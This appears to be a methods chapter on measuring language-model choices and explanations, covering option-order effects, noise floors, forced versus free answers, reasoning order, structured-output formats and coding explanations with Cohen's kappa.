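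However, the score is lenient. The model that chose the nearer flat 80 per cent of the time in one order and 40 per cent in the other would score 0.88, which is above the 0.6 threshold for consistency that Scherrer and colleagues used. Readers also need to know how often the model chose each option in each form of the question.

Their averages also need to be read with care, because a model that declined to choose can look the same as one that was evenly split. They left out invalid answers, and when a model gave no valid answer in any run of a form, they entered 50 per cent for that form.

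### Comparing flips with the noise floor

Studies with many questions often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model chooses a different option when the prompt changes. Some answers change even when the same prompt is rerun, and the flip rate across these reruns is called the noise floor.

In the flats example, suppose the researcher pairs one run in each order. The model chooses the nearer flat in the first run and the cheaper one in the second with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and does the opposite with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the flip rate is 56 per cent. Two runs in the same order also disagree, 32 per cent of the time when the nearer flat comes first and 48 per cent when it comes second. The noise floor is the average of these, 40 per cent, so swapping the order added only 16 percentage points.

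Flip rates detect order effects poorly on questions as close as this one. The extra flips equal the squared difference between the two shares, here 0.4² = 0.16. A 20-point difference between the orders would add only 4 points to the flip rate, so comparing the shares directly is more likely to detect it.

Rerunning a prompt doesn't show whether the answer depends on its wording, because a model can answer one wording very consistently and still answer another differently. Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each action was, using many wordings and scales. In the median configuration, differences between repeated runs of the same wording accounted for only about a tenth of the variation across wordings.

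### A study of 2,939 everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares many kinds of change. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to choose a verdict and then explain it in a paragraph. The options were that the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or the post gave too little information. The researchers ran each original post three times and used the majority verdict as the reference.

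They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit the posts. Surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the post in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the language of the forum. Persuasion edits added a sentence such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

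The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. In one version, the model explained before choosing. In another, they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model. In the last version, they gave the model only the post, with no instructions or options, and used a classifier to infer the verdict from its reply.

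| Flip rate | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Reasons first | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
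| No forced choice | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits falls largely within the noise floor, but their comparison somewhat favours the models. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs didn't all agree, whereas a flip is one new verdict that differs from the majority. When two runs agree and one differs, only a third of the runs depart from the majority, so 8.3 per cent of posts corresponds to roughly 3 per cent of runs. The 7.5 per cent flip rate for surface edits is higher than that, so it could be a small real effect.

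The result for point of view, 24.3 per cent, is well above either version of the noise floor. But the prompts for retold posts changed the answer labels as well as the narration, using "At_Fault", for example, in place of the forum's abbreviation, so the figure combines the effects of both changes. The four versions of the flats question avoid this problem.

The last three rows come from a much smaller sample of 100 unedited posts for each model, so a rate near 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. The sample also contained equal numbers of four verdicts, so it underrepresents blame for the other party, which was the most stable verdict and made up 55.6 per cent of the full collection. It therefore has a larger share of fragile cases than the collection behind the other rows. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that how the question is asked matters more than any edit to the posts,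 but these rows are not enough to establish that ranking. They do show that moving instructions to another part of the prompt, without changing their content, can change the verdict. Researchers using forced choices should keep the instructions in one place and report where they put them.

Changing one sentence can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which made her anxious, and asked whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After an edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Only changes that should make no difference, such as swapping two flats, can show that a choice is unstable. Persuasion edits are different because a model may reasonably treat the added sentence as evidence about the narrator.

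As in Huang's study, verdicts flipped more often in close cases, which here were posts where a model's repeated answers already varied. Rerunning each question a few times can therefore help a researcher find the ones that need the most checking.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before they answer. Their overall flip rate was 19.4 per cent, close to the rates when the way of asking changed. The fairest comparisons involve the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three forced-choice set-ups in 69.2 per cent of cases with reasoning and 67.8 per cent without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 61.3 per cent of cases, compared with 58.6 per cent for V3. These models date from early 2025, but Huang's results for newer ones also give no reason to skip the check when a model reasons first.

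### Classifying replies without a forced choice

The 55 per cent flip rate for removing the forced choice depends on the classifier as well as on the models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to label a set of free replies that deliberately included many ambiguous ones. After the researchers removed duplicates, 59 remained. The two people chose the same one of the five verdicts for 67.8 per cent of them. The classifier agreed with one person on 47.5 per cent and with the other on 55.9 per cent. It also recorded "no verdict" for 40 per cent of the replies, while the human raters did so for 15 to 19 per cent. (The paper's methods section names GPT-4.1-mini as the classifier, but one of its tables names Gemini.)

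With so much disagreement over labels, a good part of the 55 per cent may be classification error. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The two people agreed on 88.7 per cent of cases, and the classifier's agreement with them was also high. The results on blaming the narrator are therefore more reliable. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to choose, and in 9.2 per cent when they simply replied to the post. In the cases where removing the forced choice changed whether they blamed the narrator, they stopped doing so 775 times and started doing so 100 times.

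### Forced answers and what a model would say unforced

A model might choose the nearer flat in every order and wording, yet recommend neither flat when it isn't forced to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that such a discrepancy undermines forced answers as evidence of a model's opinions. They studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer.

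Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without such a prompt. Four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 75.8 per cent of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and set out arguments for both sides in 63. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, including one that said the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the instruction mentioned such consequences.

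The researchers examined two models in more detail. Changing a word or two in the question, such as "view" for "opinion", produced contradictory answers from GPT-3.5 on 23 of the 62 propositions and from Mistral 7b on 14. When they asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. They concluded that if a model picks a side only when forced to, its choice doesn't justify conclusions about the model. They recommended testing models in ways that resemble real use and limiting claims to the setting tested.

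These models date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date. No proposition moved the other way, from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself drew the models towards "agree". Counterbalancing can measure this effect by adding a negated version of each proposition. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist on the negated test.

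*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, gives the main reply. It concedes that fixed answers can't capture the full richness of an open-ended opinion, but defends the test as a consistent, manageable way to compare models on a large scale, provided that readers treat the results as positions on this test and not as unconstrained political reasoning. Röttger and colleagues recommended similarly limited claims. The defence works best for comparisons under the same conditions, such as one model before and after a rise in rent. Even under the same conditions, Huang's results are a reason for caution when comparing different models, since two models can differ in how strongly they favour "yes" or "no" as well as in their judgements.

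Huang's study also tested whether the answer format changes the decision. In one part, models had to say in their own words what they would do, without answering with a letter or a yes or no. Two other models then classified the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies, and where both found one, they always agreed on the action. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the balanced yes/no answers. For these dilemmas, then, a balanced forced choice comes close to what the models decide in free text.

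Huang removed the fixed options, but the prompt still began "You must decide". Röttger and colleagues, who asked for blog posts, also told the models to take a clear stance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed both the options and the demand for a decision, and their classifier then labelled about a fifth of the replies as containing no verdict. A forced choice may therefore represent a model's decision under pressure quite well but be a poor guide to whether the model would otherwise have decided at all.

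A researcher can measure the two separately by asking a sample of the questions in three ways: with fixed options, with an instruction to decide in free text, and with no instruction to decide. For the flats, the report might read: "When it had to answer with one letter, the model chose the nearer flat in 60 per cent of runs, with option order balanced. When we described the flats and asked only for its thoughts, it recommended the nearer flat in 35 per cent of runs, the cheaper one in 25 per cent and neither in 40 per cent." Among the unforced replies that made a recommendation, 58 per cent favoured the nearer flat, close to the forced result. Both formats would show a preference for the nearer flat, but the forced version would not show that the model often recommends neither when it is free to do so.

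## Whether to ask for reasons before or after the answer

Asking for reasons in the same prompt as the question can change the answer. In the example of the flats, the researcher might save a message by writing, "Answer with A or B, then explain your choice in one sentence." The model has then already processed the request for an explanation when it picks the letter, and it might have picked the other letter if the researcher had asked only for the choice.

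### Three places for the explanation

In a single reply, the model can give its reasons before the letter (reasons-first) or after it (answer-first). The researcher can also split the answer-first format across two turns by asking for the letter alone and then for the reasons.

Every token probability depends on all the text before it. The three designs therefore calculate the probability of A from different texts:

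$$\text{Reasons, then answer: } P(A \mid \text{question, request, reasons})$$

$$\text{Answer, then reasons: } P(A \mid \text{question, request})$$

$$\text{Reasons in a later turn: } P(A \mid \text{question})$$

The researcher can be sure that the request for reasons did not affect the choice only if the request comes in a later turn, after the model has written its letter. If the researcher then asks about a second pair of flats in the same conversation, the model may choose as if it will have to explain again, because the text already contains one "Why did you choose that flat?" Each pair therefore needs a new conversation, and the system message should not mention explanations either.

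### How often the choice changes

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured how much the two single-reply designs change a model's choices. They told models to answer a survey as an American with a given party identity and housing status (renter, owner with a mortgage or outright owner). The survey used four-point scales to ask how strongly this person would support affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home, and how they would vote on it in a referendum.

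The researchers gave three open-weight models 90 prompts in three formats: choice only, choice and then a brief explanation, and a brief explanation and then the choice. With four answers per prompt, they could compare 360 answers in each explanation format with the matching choice-only answers. They did not test asking for reasons in a later turn, but the choice-only format stands in for it because in both cases the model chooses before seeing any request for reasons.

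| Model | Same choice, answer-first | Same choice, reasons-first | Less support, reasons-first | More support, reasons-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.0% |

Writing the reasons first changed between a fifth and a third of the choices, similar to the 22.8 per cent that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for moral verdicts. Gemma's answers changed only towards less support, and its average fell by 0.356 points. For comparison, moving the project from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away lowered support among the survey's human respondents by 0.465 points. A researcher who asked Gemma for reasons first could mistake an effect of the format for Gemma's opinion about housing.

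Phi's average fell by only 0.011 points because nearly as many answers became more supportive as less supportive. Someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that the order made no difference to Phi.

The order also affected which reasons the models gave. Cai and colleagues counted keywords and found that explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Phi also mentioned uncertainty 27 points more often when it explained first. The study did not test whether writing about distance made the models less willing to support a nearby project.

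### What Phi's answer-first result suggests

Qwen and Gemma made nearly all the same choices when asked to explain them afterward as when asked only to choose. Phi's choices differed in about one case in five. The explanation cannot have directly caused this difference, because Phi wrote it after choosing. But the prompt said in advance that a justification must follow, which may have made options that are easy to justify more probable.

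Random sampling could also account for much of the difference. Cai and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not report a second run of the plain choice, so it is unknown how often Phi's answers change between identical runs. If Phi were choosing between two answers and gave its usual one 88 per cent of the time, two identical runs would disagree about as often as the two formats did. The study's main survey provides some evidence against this much randomness, since Phi gave the same answer every time in at least half of the combinations of question, party and housing situation. Its answers in the remaining combinations could still vary a lot.

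Each run also covered several questions, so if Phi explained its first answer before the next question, that explanation was in the text when it made its later choices.

Phi's result is therefore a reason to suspect that announcing an explanation can change a choice, but it doesn't establish that it does. A researcher can test this for a given model by running the same questions twice without the announcement and once with it. If the answers with the announcement differ from those in a plain run more often than the two plain runs differ from each other, the announcement has an effect.

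### Explanations and risky choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between gambles. One pair was an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 dollars or a certain 3,500. The researchers described some gambles by their probabilities and others by a list of past payoffs, and also presented each pair as losses. They asked for "A" or "B" only, for the letter plus one brief sentence of explanation, or for the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered every version ten times.

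Ge and colleagues calculated how closely each model's choices correlated with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. In the example, the agent takes the gamble, which is worth 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 dollars on average.

Most conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made choices closer to the agent's when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved their choices away again. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may respond to this request by writing more without making better decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation moved its choices away from the agent's.

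Four of the seven reasoning models hardly changed their choices: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models. The request for a sentence did not change the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, but the request for mathematics changed them considerably.

The stability of those four models may not carry over to other kinds of question. A model that calculates a gamble's expected payoff will choose the same option whether or not it has to explain itself, but no calculation can determine whether an hour a day is worth 250 euros a month.

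The prompts mentioned the letter before the explanation but did not require that order, so some models may have written the explanation first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the two orders. The study therefore shows that asking for reasons in the same message can change a decision, but not whether the request or the written reasons changed it. Asking for reasons in a later turn keeps both from affecting the answer. Ge and colleagues also cite older psychological research in which putting reasons into words changed people's judgements.

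### How a schema can set the order

A researcher who uses structured outputs may choose an order without noticing. In JSON, a common text format that labels each value with a field name, the model writes the fields from left to right. A reply about the flats such as `{"answer": "A", "reason": "It is closer to work."}` is therefore answer-first, and swapping the two fields makes it reasons-first. Constrained decoding commonly enforces the order in which the schema lists the fields.

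The processed data don't show whether the model gave its answer or its reason first, because the researcher's program looks up each field by name and puts both versions in the same two spreadsheet columns. Software that sorts field names alphabetically will put "answer" before "reason", whatever order the researcher intended. The safest check is to read a few raw replies before the program processes them, and the published method should state the order.

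Leaving out the field for reasons can matter even more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o solved 17.0 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems when the JSON reply had room only for the answer. With a reasoning field added, it solved 58.7 per cent, slightly more than the 56.3 per cent it solved in ordinary prose. Two Claude models and GPT-4o mini lost about 5 percentage points or less with the answer-only format, so models differ greatly in how much they depend on the extra field.

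Forced tool use had an even larger effect. GPT-4o mini solved 60 per cent of the problems in prose, 57 per cent when it could choose whether to use a tool, and 10 per cent when it had to submit its answer through the tool. Fan found that the forced replies contained only the tool's arguments, with no working before them. A forced tool call is a convenient way to obtain a letter, but on problems that take several steps, the letter may be little better than a guess.

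### Whether the format itself costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much harm a required format does when the model still has room to reason. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats hurt their reasoning more. The tests included school mathematics and joining the last letters of several names. In much of the work that followed, researchers attributed the decline to constrained decoding and tried to correct how it changes token probabilities.

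Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the software that enforces it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The example schemas in the paper place the reasoning before the answer, so answering first does not explain the losses in accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in free text and the change, in percentage points, when a format was required.

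| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
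| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and Nemotron 3 Nano, most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format. With otherwise identical prompts, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average from the instruction alone. Olmo 3.1 32B also looks robust, but about 16 per cent of its free-text replies to the logic puzzles were guesses without reasoning, which lowered the score its formatted replies were compared against.

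More answers changed than the fall in overall accuracy suggests. Among questions that the open-weight models got right in free text, about 24 per cent became wrong when the prompt requested a format. Overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these answers would also have changed on an identical rerun. Questions about preferences have no right or wrong answer, so a researcher would see only a different choice.

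Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting a model answer freely, then asking it to reformat the answer in a second turn. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Like a forced choice with a later follow-up, this method gives the model only one task per turn.

### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku

Fan's study seems to contradict these results. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, scored 88.7 per cent in prose and 52.5 per cent in JSON. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent, and GPT-4o from 56.2 to 44.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89 per cent. On easy school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

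Fan concludes that a required format hurts performance when a problem is already near the limit of what a model can do, because producing valid JSON competes with solving the problem. To rule out the length of the instructions as the cause, Fan also asked for the same steps in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7 per cent when it answered in prose, so most of its loss came from the format.

But for Haiku, much of the problem came from the limit on reply length. Fan's detailed JSON schema required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, among other things, and nearly half of the replies hit the token limit.

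| Haiku's reply format | Token limit | Correct | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| Detailed JSON | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| Detailed JSON | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| Detailed JSON | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

At the highest limit, the loss shrank from 36.2 to 4.7 points. Haiku scored 90.3 per cent even at the standard limit when the schema had a single reasoning field. Lee and colleagues' short schemas resemble that one, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. But the length limit doesn't explain everything, since none of GPT-4o mini's replies were cut off and a higher limit raised its score only from 34 to 36 per cent.

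Fan also disputes that the strongest models are immune. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent in prose and 91.0 per cent in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. The result for Sonnet is also uncertain, because when Fan later repeated the test with the detailed schema, Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 per cent, although its scores in the other formats were stable. Fan suspects that Anthropic had changed how it ran the model, but the repeat could equally mean that Sonnet is less robust than it first appeared.

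### Whether blocking tokens does any harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, re-examined the question with eleven open models and traced most of the apparent damage to comparisons between different prompts and output formats. They also offered a proof that constrained decoding can't lower the probability of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is among the permitted ones. In slightly simplified notation,

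$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad 0 < Z^* \le 1$$

Y* is the correct answer, P is its probability without blocking, and P_C is its probability with blocking. The researcher calculates Z* by adding up the probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to Y*, then multiplying these totals. P_C equals P divided by Z*. Since Z* is at most one, P_C is at least as large as P.

Their experiments are consistent with the proof. In the last-letter puzzle, they held the reasoning fixed and blocked invalid tokens only while a second model extracted the answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the six Qwen models in this comparison.

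Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that the prompt matters more than the blocking, but they disagree about whether blocking adds a further loss. This is partly because Lee and colleagues also enforced the format while the model was reasoning, which the proof does not cover. In one severe case, GPT-5.4 nano with XML enforced filled the answer field with remarks about how it would proceed and solved 29.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 88.9 per cent in free text. Asking it to use XML without enforcing the format lowered its score by less than 3 points.

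The proof is also less reassuring for preferences than for tests. In the earlier example of "city flat" and "country flat", blocking changed which answer was more likely. Both answers gained probability, as the proof requires, but a researcher who counts choices would report the opposite preference. Single-letter options avoid this reversal.

A plain letter is the safest answer format for a question with two options. If a study needs JSON, a small schema and a high token limit avoid the largest losses that Fan measured.

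### Matching the design to the question

If a model gives its reasons before it answers, they can influence the answer, but it may not be the answer the researcher set out to study. Asking for reasons afterwards preserves the original answer, but those reasons cannot have caused it, and models tend to write reasons that fit whatever answer is already there.

Researchers studying what a model prefers and how it explains that preference should ask for reasons in a later turn. They should also do this when they want to test the explanation against the model's other choices, so that all the choices come from the same plain question.

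Asking for reasons first is the right design for studying how written reasoning affects a decision. The researcher can compare the choices with those made without written reasons, or edit the reasons and see whether the answer changes. This order is also better when the aim is a correct answer to a multi-step problem. If a housing website shows users a recommendation below a paragraph of reasons, an audit should use the same order so that it tests the recommendations users receive.

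Asking for the answer and explanation in a single reply saves a message per question, which matters in a study with a million questions. Results from Qwen and Gemma suggest that this can be harmless, but Phi's suggest that it may not always be. Researchers can check by comparing the answers with choices made without an explanation on a sample of the questions.

In either design, the reasons a model gives apply only to the choice it made in the same run. For example, a model might pick the nearer flat when asked to answer with a letter, but pick the cheaper one after writing a paragraph about rent. The paragraph may help explain why the model picked the cheaper flat, but it does not explain why it picked the nearer one in the other run.

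## How to word the follow-up question and classify the explanations

After the model replies "A", the researcher has to decide how to ask for an explanation. "Why?" and "What change would have made you choose B?" presuppose different things about the choice and lead to different kinds of reply.

### Five wordings for one choice

| Follow-up question | What it presupposes | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
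| "Why?" | The choice had a reason, and the model can guess what puzzles the researcher | A short, general justification |
| "Why A rather than B?" | A difference between the flats decided the choice | A comparison |
| "Which facts mattered most, in order?" | Several facts mattered, some more than others | A ranked list |
| "What change would have made you choose B?" | Some change would have reversed the choice | A condition, often with a number |
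| "Did you have a reason? If there was no particular reason, say so." | Only that the model chose A | A reason, or a statement that there was none |

A ranked list is easy to turn into data because the model has already separated its reasons. But the two flats differ only in travel time and rent, so a model asked for three facts has to split one of these or add something that isn't in the description, such as a livelier neighbourhood. It is safer not to ask for a fixed number.

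Asking what would have changed the choice gives the most specific answers. A model might reply that it would have chosen flat B if flat A had cost 1,500 euros, and the researcher can then rerun the choice at that rent. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model names a fact that a rejected option lacks and the researchers add that fact and ask again. Asking about changes can mislead when something other than the flats caused the choice. If the model picked flat A because it came first, the accurate answer would be "list B first", but the question steers the model towards rents and journeys.

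The first four wordings assume there is something to explain, but models sometimes write that they have no basis for a choice. In the trolley-problem study *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, one model had to save either two criminals or two women, called the decision "essentially random", and took the group listed first. Telling the model it may give no reason makes such replies more likely, but it also lets a model with a stable preference avoid explaining it. "No particular reason" is hard to believe if the model picks the nearer flat in nearly every run, whichever option is listed first.

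### Stating the contrast

When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use his reply to show how a why-question can be misunderstood. The questioner wondered why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, and Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Researchers call the unspoken alternative the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than".

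The question "Why did you choose that flat?" also has more than one foil. The researcher probably means "rather than flat B", but the model could take it to mean "rather than asking about the tenant's budget". In that case, "Because you told me to answer with A or B" is a good answer.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people guess the foil. About 50 people read 15 short scenarios and chose what a question about each one meant. For "Why did Sally open the window?", the choices were why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, and why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Of three other groups, one judged what was likely to happen next, one judged which alternative was closest to the event, and one judged what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen meanings best, with a correlation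 of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for likelihood.

The researchers then gave the same tasks to four models. Llama 3.1 70B's most common reading matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5 7B's in 5. Random guessing would match in about 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil. Their scenarios concern other people's actions, so the match rates may differ when a model interprets a question about its own choice, but adding "rather than B" lengthens the question by only three words.

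It also sets a stricter standard for the answer. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires identifying a causal difference between them. *Why this and not that?* (2025) describes him as contrasting the causes of the first thing with the absence of corresponding causes of the second. "Flat A is ten minutes from work" is therefore incomplete without the fact that flat B is not.

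*Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025) notes that contrastive explanations are easier to understand because they leave out whatever the two options have in common. This omission can also hide part of the decision. If the model would reject any flat above 1,300 euros and both flats are within that limit, the limit will not appear in an answer to "Why A rather than B?", although it would matter if either rent rose above it. Researchers need the contrastive question to study how a model weighs two options, but they also need a broader one to study everything the model takes into account.

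### Branching from the saved choice

A researcher comparing the five wordings should not ask them one after another in the same conversation. If the model answers "Why?" by citing the shorter journey, that answer is still in its context when it is asked to rank the facts, so it will probably give a consistent ranking with travel time first. The second answer would agree with the first but add hardly any evidence.

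Branching avoids this. The researcher saves the conversation up to and including the model's "A", then makes five copies and adds a different follow-up question to each, so no copy contains the explanation from another. Besch and Gerstenberg kept their questions apart in a similar way. Each person answered only one type of question, and the models had no memory of earlier trials.

Everything except the follow-up wording should stay the same across branches: the description of the flats, their order, the letter, the system message, the model version and the temperature. The requested length should match too, because a model will usually give more reasons in three sentences than in one. The researcher should repeat the procedure with the flats in the opposite order, and branch separately from runs in which the model chose B. As a control, the researcher can also swap the letter in the saved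 conversation and check whether the model defends the other flat just as readily.

### How many explanations to sample

Explanations vary between runs, just as choices do. If a model answers with only a letter, with no reasoning trace, every conversation with the same question and the answer "A" is identical. Sampling twenty explanations from one saved conversation is then as good as sampling one explanation from each of twenty runs in which the model answered "A".

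The number needed depends on the purpose. If a reason appears in a share p of the explanations, the probability of seeing it at least once in n samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A reason that appears in one explanation in ten has a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five explanations, 65 per cent in ten and 88 per cent in twenty. Twenty explanations per choice are therefore a reasonable start for finding which reasons occur. Estimating how often a reason occurs takes up to 96 explanations per wording for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the same number of samples as estimating how often a model makes a choice.

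Studies with hundreds of questions can use fewer replies per question if they report only averages. The trolley-problem study collected five replies per scenario from most models.

### From free text to categories

To count reasons, the researcher needs a list of categories with a definition and an example for each. For the flats, the list might be travel time, rent, position or label, no particular reason, and other. A small pilot sample helps find unexpected categories. After that, the list should stay fixed, because a researcher who changes it while reading the main data can shape it to fit a favoured result.

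The researcher must also decide whether an explanation can belong to several categories. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Conscience conflict?*, allowed only one. They gave five open-weight models six moral dilemmas, ten times each, and asked them to choose one of three actions and justify the choice in writing. One annotator then assigned each of the 300 justifications to whichever of seven types of ethical reasoning dominated it.

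Hota and Jokinen's examples show how difficult it can be to classify explanations. In one dilemma, a bridesmaid learns that her best friend's fiancé is an embezzler. One justification for telling the friend was that silence would betray her trust, which the annotator coded as virtue ethics. Another was that the friend shouldn't be left to enter a marriage built on lies, which the annotator coded as care ethics. A second person could easily have reversed these labels. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that relying on a single annotator introduces subjectivity, and call for several annotators and a formal measure of agreement.

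The two coders should work independently from the same definitions. Where possible, they should not know the option order or the study's hypothesis.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders each sort the same 100 explanations into three categories. The rows of this invented table are the first coder's labels, and the columns are the second coder's.

| | Travel time | Rent | Other | Total |
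|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 60 | 4 | 6 | 70 |
| Rent | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Other | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 19 | 13 | 100 |

The coders agree on 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 explanations. That sounds high, but both use "travel time" for about two thirds of the explanations, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Multiplying their shares for each category and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance:

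$$p_e = 0.70\times0.68 + 0.20\times0.19 + 0.10\times0.13 = 0.527$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.78-0.527}{1-0.527} = 0.53$$

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Here the coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table shows low agreement on "other", which the first coder used ten times and the second chose in only four of those cases. The coders should discuss their disagreements, sharpen the definitions and then code a fresh sample, since agreement on explanations they have already discussed proves little. If an explanation can have several categories, they can mark each category as present or absent and calculate a kappa for each.

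### Checking a model that classifies

Two people can code a few hundred explanations but not a hundred thousand, so for larger studies researchers give a language model the same definitions and have it assign the categories. They first need to compare its labels with the human coders' labels on explanations that weren't used to write its instructions.

This check should measure agreement for each category as well as overall. A classifier that recognises "travel time" reliably but misses most cases of "no particular reason" can still have high overall agreement if the second category is rare. The sample should also include explanations from every follow-up wording, because a classifier may be accurate on ranked lists but poor on vague answers to "Why?", and that difference would look like an effect of the wording.

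### The trolley-problem study

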